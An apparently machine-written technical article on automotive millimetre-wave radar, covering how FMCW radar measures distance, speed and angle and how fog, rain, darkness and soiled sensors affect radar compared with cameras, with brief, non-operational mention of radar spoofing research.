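# Millimetre-wave radar in autonomous vehicles: reliability in bad weather and vulnerability to adversarial attack

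## How a car's radar and camera measure the road

Millimetre-wave radar finds objects by sending out radio waves a few millimetres long and analysing the echoes. Car radars work mostly at 76 to 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm. Carmakers use them for emergency braking, blind-spot warnings, and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the car ahead. Most cars with advanced driver assistance also carry cameras, and some add lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

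Radar is useful partly because fog, rain, glare and darkness weaken it far less than they weaken cameras. But a car radar accepts any radio signal that resembles its own echo, and researchers have used this to hide real objects from it and make it detect false ones. Both facts follow from how radar takes measurements, which differs from how a camera does at almost every step.

### From light to a list of objects

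A camera collects light without emitting any. The light comes from the sun, a street lamp, another vehicle or the car's own headlamps, and a lens focuses it on a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell records how much red, green or blue light fell on it. The output is a grid of numbers, refreshed many times a second.

A neural network identifies objects from the grid. Engineers train this software on a very large number of road images in which people have marked the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, adjusting its internal settings until its output matches the marks. For each object in a new image, the network outputs a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a three-dimensional box with a position, size and heading.

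The position is the hard part. A photograph flattens the scene, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill exactly the same pixels. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, call distance the dominant source of error when a network works from a single image. Many such networks rely on one relation from the geometry of a pinhole camera:

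z = F · H / h

Here z is the distance, F is the focal length of the camera in pixels, H is the real height of the object and h is its height in the image. Suppose F is 1,000 pixels and a car 1.5 m tall is 30 pixels tall in the image. The formula puts it 50 m away. If the network measures 29 pixels instead of 30, the answer becomes almost 52 m. The camera doesn't measure H, so the network has to guess it from what the vehicle looks like. If the network guesses 1.5 m but the vehicle is a van 1.8 m tall, the formula still gives 50 m when the true distance is 60 m.

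Zhang and colleagues found a further error in the formula itself. An object's height in the image depends on the distance to its nearest edge, so the formula gives that distance, but the detector is supposed to report the distance to the object's centre. For a car seen directly from behind, the difference is half the car's length, a little over 2 m. The error remained when they used the true values of F, H and h, and it grew with the object's size. Their correction adds half the object's length along the line of sight, which the network must also estimate from appearance.

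With that correction, their system scored about 30 out of 100 on the easy objects and 18 on the hard ones in KITTI, a public collection of driving images used to compare methods. The system could find a car and still get no credit, because KITTI counts a detection only if the predicted box and the true one share at least 70% of their combined volume. For a car 4.5 m long, a box of exactly the right size fails if it is more than about 0.8 m too near or too far. The scores mostly reflect how rarely a single image gives distance to within a metre.

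Using several cameras reduces the ambiguity, according to the review of earlier work in *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles* (2026). The software projects each camera's view onto a shared overhead map of the road, called a bird's-eye view, and looks for objects there. *Fusion4CA* (2026) divides these methods into two families. Some estimate a distance for each part of the image and then project it, which works badly for distant objects and surfaces without texture. Others train a large network to make the projection directly, which needs much more training data and computing power. Both still infer distance, and *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) lists low light, long range and partly hidden objects as the conditions in which the estimates are least reliable.

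### Distance from a chirp

Radar measures distance directly. Cars usually use frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar, which transmits a tone whose frequency climbs steadily, drops back and climbs again. Each climb is a chirp. A chirp's slope S is its bandwidth B, the amount its frequency climbs, divided by its duration T. *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), a white paper from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, gives an example chirp that climbs from 77 to 81 GHz in 40 microseconds, a slope of 100 MHz per microsecond.

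An object at distance R sends back an echo after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip there and back. By then the transmitter has moved further up the chirp. The echo is a late copy of the same climb, so its frequency stays below the transmitted frequency by a fixed amount, equal to the slope times the delay. A circuit called a mixer combines the two signals and puts out a new one at exactly that difference, the beat frequency f. Since f = S · 2R/c, the distance is:

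R = c · f / (2S)

If the chirp's slope is 30 MHz per microsecond and a car is 50 m ahead, the wave travels 100 m there and back, which takes a third of a microsecond. The transmitted frequency rises by about 10 MHz in that time, and this difference is the beat frequency. A car at 100 m gives 20 MHz. The chirp itself is at about 77 GHz, which would be very hard to sample directly, but cheap electronics can digitise a signal of 10 or 20 MHz. A gentler slope lowers the beat frequency. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, give typical beat frequencies of a few hundred kHz for objects within 100 m, which is consistent with a slope well under 1 MHz per microsecond.

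A real road returns many echoes at once, and each adds its own tone to the mixer's output. The radar separates them with a Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into the frequencies that make it up. The result is a row of peaks, one for each distance at which something reflected. Two objects close together give two tones close together, and at some point the peaks merge. Over a chirp of duration T, the transform can separate tones that differ by more than 1/T. A gap of ΔR between two objects shifts the beat frequency by 2SΔR/c, and S times T is simply the bandwidth B, so the smallest gap that the radar can resolve is:

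ΔR = c / (2B)

The smallest difference in distance that the radar can resolve depends only on the sweep's bandwidth. A 1 GHz sweep can separate objects 15 cm apart, and a 4 GHz sweep can separate objects 3.75 cm apart. In the worked example, the 1 GHz sweep lasts about 33 microseconds. A second car at 50.15 m would produce a beat frequency 30 kHz higher than the first car's, which is the smallest difference a 33-microsecond observation can resolve.

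Those are theoretical limits, and actual products fall short of them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, lists typical figures for car radars in *Systems characteristics of automotive radars operating in the frequency band 76-81 GHz* (2018). The long-range radar behind the front bumper reaches up to 250 m and has up to 1 GHz of bandwidth, but its listed range resolution is 75 cm, five times coarser than the formula allows at that bandwidth. A 200 MHz sweep would be enough for 75 cm. The high-resolution radars for corners and close range sweep 2 to 4 GHz, reach 100 m at most, and have a listed resolution of 7.5 cm, which matches the formula for a 2 GHz sweep. The ITU gives 10 to 40 microseconds as the typical duration of a fast chirp, so the duration in the worked example is realistic.

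### Speed and direction from phase

Speed comes from comparing one chirp with the next. Suppose the car ahead is closing at 10 m/s and the radar sends a chirp every 40 microseconds. Between two chirps the car moves 0.4 mm. The beat frequency changes by about 80 Hz out of 10 million, far too little to notice. The phase of the beat signal, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave starts, changes a great deal, because 0.4 mm is a tenth of a wavelength and the echo covers it twice. The phase turns by about 74 degrees. In general:

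v = λ · Δφ / (4πT)

where λ is the wavelength, Δφ the change in phase and T now the time from the start of one chirp to the start of the next. The radar needs no second look at the distance and no guess about what the object is. This speed is also independent of the distance reading, so a later processing step can compare the two.

The method can measure relative speed only up to a limit. Phase repeats after a full circle, so if it turns by more than half a circle between chirps, a fast approach looks the same as a slower retreat. With chirps 40 microseconds apart, the limit is about 24 m/s (88 km/h), which two cars approaching each other on a country road easily exceed. Sending the chirps closer together raises the limit.

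To separate objects at the same distance by speed, the radar sends a group of chirps, called a frame, and runs a second Fourier transform across it. Two chirps are not enough because the objects' echoes fall into one peak. With a frame, the radar can tell an oncoming car from a parked one because the phases of their echoes change at different rates. Komissarov and Wool put the usual number of chirps in a frame at 50 to 1,000. A longer frame can distinguish smaller differences in speed. For example, 256 chirps at 40-microsecond intervals can separate two objects whose speeds differ by about 0.2 m/s.

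Movement slightly shifts the distance reading. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives the beat frequency as the sum of a part due to distance and a part due to speed. For a car closing at 30 m/s, the speed part is about 15 kHz, which would change the distance in the worked example by about 8 cm. Iovescu and Rao treat this as a small effect that the radar can correct once it has measured the speed.

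For direction the radar needs at least two receiving antennas side by side. An echo from straight ahead reaches both at the same moment. An echo from one side travels a little further to the second antenna, and the extra path shows up as a phase difference:

sin θ = λ · Δφ / (2πl)

where θ is the angle from straight ahead and l the spacing between the antennas. Take a car 50 m ahead in the next lane, 3.5 m to the side, which is an angle of 4 degrees. With antennas half a wavelength apart the phase difference is about 13 degrees. That spacing gives the widest possible view, 90 degrees to either side, although the estimate is most accurate near the centre and worsens towards the edges.

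Radar is weakest at measuring direction. How finely it can separate two angles depends on the width of its antenna array, and a car has limited room and budget for antennas. *Self-Supervised Learning for Enhancing Angular Resolution in Automotive MIMO Radars* (2023) points out that this matters most for two vehicles side by side at the same speed, because the radar cannot separate them by distance or speed. Manufacturers widen the array with a technique called MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output). Several antennas transmit signals that the receiver can tell apart, and each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas acts as one element of a larger, virtual array. The test radar in *Perception Through 2D-MIMO FMCW Automotive Radar Under Adverse Weather* (2021) had 12 transmitting and 16 receiving antennas, which make 192 pairs. Some of these overlap, and the longest unbroken row had 86 elements.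 The usual rule of thumb, wavelength divided by array width, gives such a row an angular resolution of a little over 1 degree.

### From peaks to objects

At this stage the radar holds a large table of signal strengths, with a cell for every combination of distance, speed and angle. Most cells contain only noise. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *4D Millimeter-Wave Radar in Autonomous Driving*, describe how the radar finds the others. It compares each cell with its neighbours and keeps it only if it stands out clearly. This is called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, because the threshold rises where the surroundings are noisy and falls where they are quiet, which keeps the share of false detections roughly steady. Some radars apply CFAR to the full table. Others save computing by applying it to distance and speed alone, then working out angles only for the cells that pass.

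Applying the threshold discards some information. A large vehicle spreads over several neighbouring cells, so parts of it raise the threshold for other parts, and some of its echo is lost. A weak echo, perhaps from a pedestrian, may never pass. In *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, a review of research up to August 2026, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that anything below the threshold is removed before trained software can use it. *STAR* (2026) adds that the data to keep are usually chosen without regard to the detection task that follows. Several research groups therefore now train networks on the full table, though this means processing far more data.

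The remaining data form a point cloud, a list of reflections. Each entry gives a position, a speed towards or away from the radar, and usually the strength of the echo. Many radars convert that strength into a radar cross-section, a measure in square metres of how strongly an object reflects radar back to its source. It depends on the object's material and shape and on the angle at which the wave arrives, so the same car can give quite different values from behind and from the side. The points in *SFGFusion* (2025) also include a second speed, corrected for the motion of the car carrying the radar, so a parked car has a speed of zero however fast the radar is approaching it.

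A trained network groups the points into objects. In a common design, it divides the road, seen from above, into small squares, gathers the points over each square into a vertical column called a pillar, and searches the resulting map for patterns that match vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians. It outputs the same kind of box as the camera's network. Radar points are sparse, so designers often combine several frames. *Sparse4D-Radar* (2026), for example, merges three consecutive frames and records when each point arrived. Wu and colleagues warn that antenna layout, chirp design and threshold settings differ between radar models, so a network trained on one model may learn the peculiarities of its processing instead of general features of radar echoes.

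An ordinary car radar does not check where a signal came from, and every forged-echo attack relies on this. The mixer combines whatever reaches the antenna with the current chirp, and any resulting tone within the receiver's band becomes a peak. Graff and Humphreys (2023) explain in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* that the timing and frequency of a false signal determine the distance and speed at which a false object appears. The false signal must closely match the radar's chirp, because at any instant a fast-chirp radar is sensitive only to a narrow slice of spectrum that moves with the chirp. A stray transmission is therefore unlikely to be mistaken for an object.

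### What 4D imaging radar adds

Older car radars have their antennas in a horizontal row. They measure distance, horizontal angle and speed, but barely measure height, if at all. A bridge over the road and a lorry stopped under it can therefore look much alike, since both are stationary objects straight ahead that reflect strongly. 4D imaging radar also has antennas spaced vertically, so it measures the height angle as a fourth quantity. Its larger number of antennas sharpens the horizontal angle and produces more points for each object. Han and colleagues describe two ways manufacturers build these radars, by linking several standard radar chips or by fitting more antennas on a single chip.

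Imaging radar produces less detail than its name suggests. *A Point Cloud Enhancement Method for 4D mmWave Radar Imagery* (2024) reports an array design that reached a resolution of 1 degree horizontally and 5 degrees vertically in simulation. At 50 m, that is a patch about 0.9 m wide and 4.4 m high, within which the radar cannot separate two reflections at the same distance and speed. It can locate a single strong reflection more finely, so it can tell that a bridge is overhead, but it cannot trace a pedestrian's outline. Wu and colleagues still describe the point clouds as sparser and less complete than lidar's. The radar also measures only speed towards or away from it, so a cyclist crossing at a right angle to its line of sight registers almost no speed.

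Han and colleagues compare the sensors as follows.

| | Older car radar | 4D imaging radar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in distance | High | High | Low |
| Detail in horizontal angle | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Detail in height angle | None | High | Moderate |
| Detail in speed | High | High | None |
| Reach | High | High | Low |

The camera's "moderate" rating for angle seems too low if it refers to fine detail. An image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees has about 0.03 degrees per pixel, roughly thirty times finer than the simulated radar's 1 degree. The rating makes more sense if it describes how well each sensor locates an object in space, because the camera's distance estimates are uncertain.

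Radar lacks fine detail. A camera can read a speed limit sign, see which lamp of a traffic light is lit, follow the painted edge of a lane and recognise a pedestrian by shape. Radar cannot tell a red lamp from a green one, because both reflect radio waves alike. But it measures distance and speed, which a camera has to infer, without needing to identify the object. Sensor fusion uses this difference by combining readings from several sensors into one account of the surroundings. Wu and colleagues found that pairings of camera and radar make up the largest share of recent work on fusion for detecting objects with 4D radar. Most of these systems use the radar points to place the camera's image features at the right distance, and the image to fill in the shape between those few points.

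## Why fog, rain and darkness affect cameras more than radar

Fog can hide a car from a camera at 50 m while leaving its radar echo almost unchanged, because radar has a much longer wavelength than visible light. Darkness and sun glare affect cameras because cameras rely on light from other sources. Water, snow and dirt on the sensor can also cause failures, and radar loses much of its advantage in these cases.

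### Droplet size and wavelength

Visible light has wavelengths of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A 77 GHz radar wave is 3.9 mm long, about 7,000 times longer than green light. Fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 micrometres, according to *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026). Raindrops are typically 0.5 to 5 mm in diameter, according to *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (Li, Bamminger and colleagues, 2023). Most fog droplets are therefore many times wider than the wavelength of light, but at most about a hundredth of the radar's wavelength. Raindrops are close in size to the radar's wavelength.

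A fog droplet bends and reflects the light that strikes it, as a tiny glass ball would, and diffracts light that passes close to its edge. Together these effects divert about twice as much light as strikes the droplet. The water absorbs almost no light.

Radar wavelengths are so much longer than a fog droplet that the electric field is nearly uniform across the droplet at any instant. The field moves the charges in the water back and forth together, so the droplet radiates like a tiny antenna, a process called Rayleigh scattering. The scattered power grows with the sixth power of the droplet's diameter and falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so halving the diameter cuts it by a factor of 64. Fog droplets scatter so little of a radar wave that they weaken it more by absorbing a small amount of its energy as heat.

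Radar's loss in fog depends on the total mass of water in the path, while the loss of light depends on the droplets' total cross-sectional area. Dense fog holds about half a gram of water per cubic metre, so a beam one square metre in cross-section passes through 50 g of water over 100 m. That would form a sheet only 0.05 mm thick, so the radar wave crosses very little water. In droplets 25 micrometres wide, the same 50 g has a combined cross-section of 3 m², so light meets about three droplets on average over that distance.

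### Contrast in fog

A camera loses sight of a distant object mainly because the fog itself is bright. Droplets scatter light from the sky into the lens, and this airlight lays a pale veil over the scene. Panwar and colleagues add fog to clear images with the standard formula for the brightness of a pixel:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance, and β the fraction of light that the fog removes per metre. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through. As t falls, every object fades towards the same value, A. An object against the horizon, where the background already has brightness A, differs from it by (J − A) · t. Dividing by A gives the contrast law:

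C = C₀ · exp(−βd)

C₀ is the object's contrast at close range. Meteorologists call the relation Koschmieder's law, after the physicist who published it in 1924.

Drivers and weather stations quote visibility, V, instead of β. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* gives the usual definition, which is the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives β ≈ 3/V, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The 5% threshold is a convention, and Koschmieder used 2%, which would give a longer visibility for the same fog.

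In fog with 50 m visibility, β is 0.06 per metre. An object 25 m away keeps 22% of its contrast, one at 50 m keeps 5%, and one at 100 m keeps exp(−6), or 0.25%. If the fog has a brightness of 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a black car appears at about 155 from 25 m away, at 190 from 50 m, and at 199.5 from 100 m, which is only half a step darker than the fog.

Recording brightness in finer steps is of limited help to a camera, because light arrives as individual photons and the number a cell counts varies randomly. A count of 10,000 varies by about 1% from one exposure to the next. This variation is four times the contrast of the car at 100 m. Software can average many cells to recover a large shape, but this loses the outline that a detector uses to recognise the shape as a car.

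The law assumes that fog and daylight are even along the line of sight and that the object stands against the horizon. Neither assumption holds at night. A car's headlamps light the nearest fog most strongly, so much of the light scattered back to the camera comes from the first few metres. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, recorded their brightest night images in fog and attributed this partly to droplets scattering the vehicle's own light. Lamps are easier to see than unlit objects. WMO gives the light reaching an observer from a lamp as I · exp(−βd)/d², where I is the lamp's intensity, and a strong lamp against a dark background can remain visible beyond the stated visibility. A camera may therefore detect a car's tail lamps when it can no longer see the body.

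### Fog and the radar echo

Engineers express losses along a path in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the power, a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth, and losses along a path add up. For fog, ITU's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023) gives the loss per kilometre as:

γ = K · ρ

Here ρ is the mass of liquid water in grams per cubic metre, and K is a coefficient that depends on frequency and temperature. The ITU derives K from the electrical properties of water and Rayleigh scattering, and considers the formula valid for droplets up to about 0.1 mm and frequencies up to 200 GHz. At 77 GHz and 10 °C, K is 3.15. According to the ITU, thick fog with visibility of about 50 m contains 0.5 g of water per cubic metre, so the radar wave loses 1.6 dB per kilometre.

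A radar wave travels out and back, so it crosses 200 m of fog to detect an object 100 m away. It loses 0.3 dB in total, which leaves the echo with 93% of the power it would have in clear air. Colder fog absorbs slightly more, but the loss is still only 0.35 dB at 0 °C. In the same fog, visible light loses 260 dB per kilometre, about 165 times the radar's loss in decibels. The figure for light comes from the formula 13/V in ITU's *Prediction methods required for the design of terrestrial free-space optical links* (2025), where V is the visibility in kilometres.

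Panwar and colleagues relied on this physics when they built their dataset. They added fog to the camera images and lidar data but left the radar data unchanged, arguing that artificial radar fog would add an error that real radar doesn't have. The formula supports that choice. They also report that radar improved detection at every fog density, but this isn't separate evidence that radar works in fog, because they assumed it does when they built the dataset.

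### Rain and snow

*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2026 survey, ranks rain as the weather that affects radar most, because raindrops are often about as large as the radar's wavelength. At that size, the wave's electric field varies across the drop, so different parts of the drop respond out of step, and the drop scatters and absorbs a substantial share of the wave. Raindrops can also disturb the phase of the echo, which the radar uses to calculate speed and direction.

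The standard estimate of the loss is a power law in ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005):

γ = k · R^α

R is the rain rate in millimetres per hour, and the ITU fitted k and α to scattering calculations for each frequency. At 77 GHz, k is 1.132 and α is 0.718 for a wave whose electric field oscillates horizontally. Attenuation is slightly lower if the field oscillates vertically. Rain of 10 mm per hour attenuates the horizontally polarised wave by 5.9 dB per kilometre, and rain of 50 mm per hour by 18.8 dB per kilometre. The attenuation in decibels only about triples when the rain rate rises fivefold, partly because heavier rain has larger drops, which fall faster and spend less time in the air.

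The ITU also gives a law of the same form for light. Together with the fog formulas, it allows a comparison at a distance of 100 m:

| Weather | Radar loss, out and back | Echo power left | Light loss per km | Image contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog, visibility 300 m | 0.03 dB | 99% | 43 dB | 37% |
| Dense fog, visibility 50 m | 0.3 dB | 93% | 260 dB | 0.25% |
| Moderate rain, 10 mm per hour | 1.2 dB | 76% | 5.7 dB | 88% |
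| Heavy rain, 50 mm per hour | 3.8 dB | 42% | 16 dB | 69% |

The rain labels are approximate because researchers disagree about what counts as heavy. Li and colleagues, for example, call 25 mm per hour moderate. The contrast figures for rain are also approximate, since the WMO warns that the link between light loss and visibility is less reliable for rain than for fog. At 50 mm per hour, the light loss alone ranges from 11 to 20 dB per kilometre, depending on the mix of drop sizes.

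Rain in the air weakens light and radar by about the same amount per kilometre, and the radar wave has to travel the distance twice. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, compared 77 GHz radar with 905 nm lidar and found that both cope with heavy rain, while only the lidar suffers badly in fog. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2021 survey, reports a much larger difference, with losses of about 10 dB per kilometre for radar and 35 dB for lidar when rain falls at 25 mm per hour. The radar figure agrees with the ITU's formula for rain. The lidar figure is more than three times what the ITU's formula for light gives at that rain rate, and it matches the ITU's formula for fog with a visibility of half a kilometre, so it probably describes fog more than rain.

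In clear air, the power of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a car at 50 m returns 16 times as much power as the same car at 100 m. A modest loss of power in fog or rain therefore shortens the distance at which the radar can detect a car, but does not stop it from detecting closer ones. By the ITU's formulas, a radar that can only just detect a certain car at 250 m in dry air would detect it up to about 240 m away in dense fog, 215 m in rain of 10 mm per hour and 170 m in rain of 50 mm per hour.

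Srivastav and Mandal describe car radar as immune to bad weather, which is fair for fog and for short distances but too strong for long-range radar in a cloudburst. Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which rain of 150 mm per hour cut the detection range to 45% of normal. The calculation used above gives about 53%, but it leaves out echoes from the raindrops, which tests have also measured and which make distant objects harder to pick out.

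Rain affects cameras more than the table suggests. Drops close to the lens leave streaks in the image, and a wet road reflects lamps and sky. Tyres also throw up spray, which has much finer droplets than rain and obscures the image as fog does. Spray affects radar less. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception to Facilitate Complex Real-World*, a 2021 paper, cites a test in which spray was mostly too fine to reflect the radar wave, but notes that the result probably depends on the vehicle and the depth of water on the road.

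Wet snow weakens radar signals more than dry snow does. Liquid water absorbs millimetre waves because its molecules turn with the wave's electric field, whereas the molecules in ice are locked in place. The 2021 survey of bad weather gives a radar loss of about 6 dB per kilometre for snow falling at 10 mm per hour, when visibility is below 100 m. In those conditions, the radar echo from an object 100 m away would weaken by 1.2 dB, while the object would lose at least 95% of its visible contrast. The 6 dB figure may be too high for dry snow, because it is almost identical to the ITU's value for rain at the same rate.

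### Darkness and sun glare

Radar works as well at midnight as at noon because it transmits the waves it measures. The sun also radiates at 77 GHz, but it adds far less noise than the radar's own electronics. A camera has much less light available at night. Direct sunlight on a road is about 10,000 times as bright as the light from a typical street lamp.

In the dark, a camera can collect light for longer, amplify the signal, or do both. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the random variation in the photon count, which makes the image grainy. A longer exposure blurs anything that moves across the image. In the earlier example, a car 50 m away appeared 30 pixels tall to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the camera's own car turns at 20 degrees per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, the whole scene shifts by 7 pixels. This blurs the distant car's edges by almost a quarter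 of its height, which must be measured to within a pixel to estimate the car's distance. Sezgin and colleagues found their blurriest images at night and suggested that the camera had lengthened its exposure automatically.

Headlamps help cameras only at limited range, because the light reaching an object falls with the square of its distance. A pedestrian at 100 m receives a quarter of the light that one at 50 m does, and dark clothing reflects little of it. Radar echoes fade even faster with distance, but they do so equally by day and night, so designers can plan for it.

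Cameras also struggle with glare, when they receive too much light. Each cell in an image sensor can hold only a limited charge, and once it is full the camera records white. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing*, a 2020 thesis, notes that very bright light saturates a camera in this way. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene that it can record at once, and for a simple sensor it is about 1,000 to 1. A road with a low sun ahead and a pedestrian in shadow can far exceed that. The camera must then either expose for the sky and record the pedestrian as black, or expose for the pedestrian and record the sky and everything near the sun as white.

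Many car cameras combine a long and a short exposure to capture a wider range of brightness. This helps with shadows, but a moving object can be in a different place in each exposure. It also doesn't remove light that scatters inside the lens or off a dirty windscreen and covers the image like airlight. Glare makes lane markings especially hard to detect because, as Li and colleagues explain, the camera finds them by the difference in brightness between the paint and the road. Low sun on wet asphalt can erase that difference.

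Sun glare also disturbs other optical equipment. For fixed optical links between buildings, the ITU recommends placing the receiver so that the sun never lies along its line of sight. Cameras on a car cannot always avoid the sun this way, because the car has to follow the road.

### Water, snow and dirt on the sensor

A sensor can fail in clear air if something covers it. A camera usually sits behind the windscreen, and a car radar behind a plastic cover called the radome, which is often part of the bumper or grille. A covering on either surface weakens the signal within millimetres of the sensor, so it affects the detection of near and distant objects alike.

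Each drop of water on the windscreen acts as a small lens and shows a distorted, out-of-focus picture of the scene. In the earlier example, a drop 3 mm wide on glass 5 cm in front of the camera covers about 60 pixels, twice the height of the car at 50 m. Wipers clear the glass with each stroke, but Li and colleagues note that heavier rain can shorten the camera's view until the driver assistance shuts down.

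Far less water is enough to cause trouble on a radar cover. The ITU's fog model includes a formula for the electrical properties of water, which also determine how a thin film behaves. At 77 GHz and 10 °C, a continuous film 0.1 mm thick reflects or absorbs about three-quarters of the power passing through it. The wave crosses the film twice, going out and coming back, so the echo loses about 12.5 dB in total. That is more than three times the loss from heavy rain over 100 m, and it would cut the reach of the 250 m radar to about 120 m. An even film is a bad case, and water on a real cover tends to gather in drops and streaks, especially if the plastic repels it.

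Uneven water can also distort the direction a radar measures, because radar waves travel more slowly through water. A film 0.1 mm thick in front of one antenna delays its signal by about 16 degrees of phase. A car in the next lane, 50 m ahead, produces a phase difference of only 13 degrees between neighbouring antennas. A wet patch over some of the antennas could therefore shift the car's measured position by about a lane's width, or blur it. The 2021 paper on factors that influence radar describes the effect as unwanted focusing of the rays.

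Signal loss from water on a radar's cover is also hard to separate from loss in the air. Sezgin and colleagues got fewer radar detections from their test car in rain and fog than in dry air, over distances of 20 m or less. The ITU's formulas predict a loss of less than 1.5 dB at that distance, even in the heaviest rain they tested, 98 mm per hour. Sezgin and colleagues suggested that drops or a film of water on the cover might be responsible. Fog can also wet the cover, so a radar can perform badly in fog even though the fog between it and the car ahead has almost no effect.

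Ice affects radar much less than water does, because ice with no liquid water in it absorbs very little at 77 GHz. The same 2021 paper cites a study that found that a layer of ice on the sensor had no effect. Slush and melting snow contain liquid water, so they behave more like a wet film. Dry dust is nearly transparent to radar because its grains are far smaller than the wavelength, but wet mud can block the signal. Any of these can block a camera's view if they cover its lens or the windscreen, and even a thin layer of dust spreads glare across the image.

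The sensors' positions also matter. A windscreen camera sits high, behind glass that the wipers clean. The long-range radar sits low at the front, where the wheels of vehicles ahead throw slush and dirty water, and it usually has no wiper.

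## What weather tests measured, and where radar fails by itself

A weather test can measure whether a sensor still receives a usable signal from an object, for example by counting the radar points on a car, or whether the software still recognises the object and locates it correctly. Radar does very well on the first measure in fog and darkness. Its results on the second are weaker, and they depend at least as much on the type of object as on the weather.

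### Controlled rain, fog and darkness

Sezgin and colleagues tested radar, lidar and a camera in an indoor hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, that can produce rain and fog. The sensors stood still while a white Audi Q2 drove towards them from 20 m away at 15 to 20 km/h. The team repeated the approach in dry air, in rain of 16 and 98 mm per hour, and in fog with a visibility of about 8 m, both in daylight and with the hall blacked out.

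The radar test counted the points returned from the car. The count stayed high in all conditions, though heavy rain lowered it most. The camera test recorded the confidence score that YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, gave the car. In daylight, fog cut the score sharply until the car was close. This fits the contrast law, by which a car 20 m away keeps only about 0.06% of its contrast when visibility is 8 m. Daytime rain had much less effect over these short distances. At night the detector often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. Lidar returned about 14,000 points from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog.

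The radar and camera results aren't directly comparable, because the camera's software had to recognise a car, while the radar only had to return points. The test shows that the radar signal still came back, but not whether software could recognise the car from it. It also covered no more than 20 m, a distance over which the signal weakens little in the air, even in a cloudburst.

Li and colleagues ran tests with moving cars at an outdoor track in St. Valentin, Austria, where a rain plant covers 100 m of road. Their car carried a Mobileye camera and a Continental long-range radar, both standard automotive products. It followed or approached other cars, some of which changed lanes or cut in ahead of it, on dry and wet roads and in rain of 25 and 100 mm per hour. The night tests had good artificial light. A more precise lidar on the roof provided the reference positions. The team collected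 278 valid runs and more than 80,000 readings per sensor.

The study focused on lateral error, which is how far left or right of its true position a sensor places a car. The table gives the average error in metres under the rain plant and the spread, the width of the band containing the middle half of the errors.

| Condition | Camera average | Camera spread | Radar average | Radar spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
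| Day, dry | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Day, wet road | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Day, rain 25 mm per hour | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Day, rain 100 mm per hour | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Night, dry | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Night, rain 25 mm per hour | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Heavy rain widened the spread of the camera's errors by more than half and the radar's by about 7%. The camera was still more precise in every condition, partly because its wipers were running. The camera's average errors are so small compared with their spread that errors to the left and right probably cancelled out, so the spread is the better guide. The radar's average error of about half a metre looks more like a constant shift to one side, which could come from the mounting or from the part of the car that reflects most strongly. Li and colleagues blame the radar's wide beam and its small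 number of points.

Some of the differences between conditions may be due to chance. In moderate rain the radar produced 109 outlying readings by day and 196 at night, although darkness cannot affect it. The figures also cover only cars that a sensor had already reported, so they don't measure how many it missed. Over the full range of distances, beyond the rain plant, the radar's average lateral error was 1.46 m, enough to place part of a car in the wrong lane, while the camera's was 0.62 m. But the radar tracked cars out to about 200 m, twice the camera's reliable range.

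Darkness without street lighting is a harder test for a camera. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, rates car safety. Its 2026 rules add "robustness layers", which repeat the standard braking tests with one thing changed, such as the lighting, the clutter beside the road, or the target's speed or heading. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a paper for the 2026 ESV vehicle-safety conference, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how these changes affect the sensors themselves. They fitted an automotive-grade long-range radar and windscreen camera to a saloon car, drove it towards artificial targets on a proving ground, and checked each sensor's output against satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm.

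At night the camera detected the targets less often and estimated their distance and speed less accurately, while the radar's results barely changed. The radar's clearest error was misjudging the lateral position of a stationary car in a test with a changed heading, probably because the strongest reflection moves from the middle of the bumper to a corner. Clutter near a stationary target caused only small errors in distance. When the target crossed from the side, neither sensor usually detected it soon enough to be useful, because both point forwards and the radar's long-range beam covers only 9 degrees to either side.

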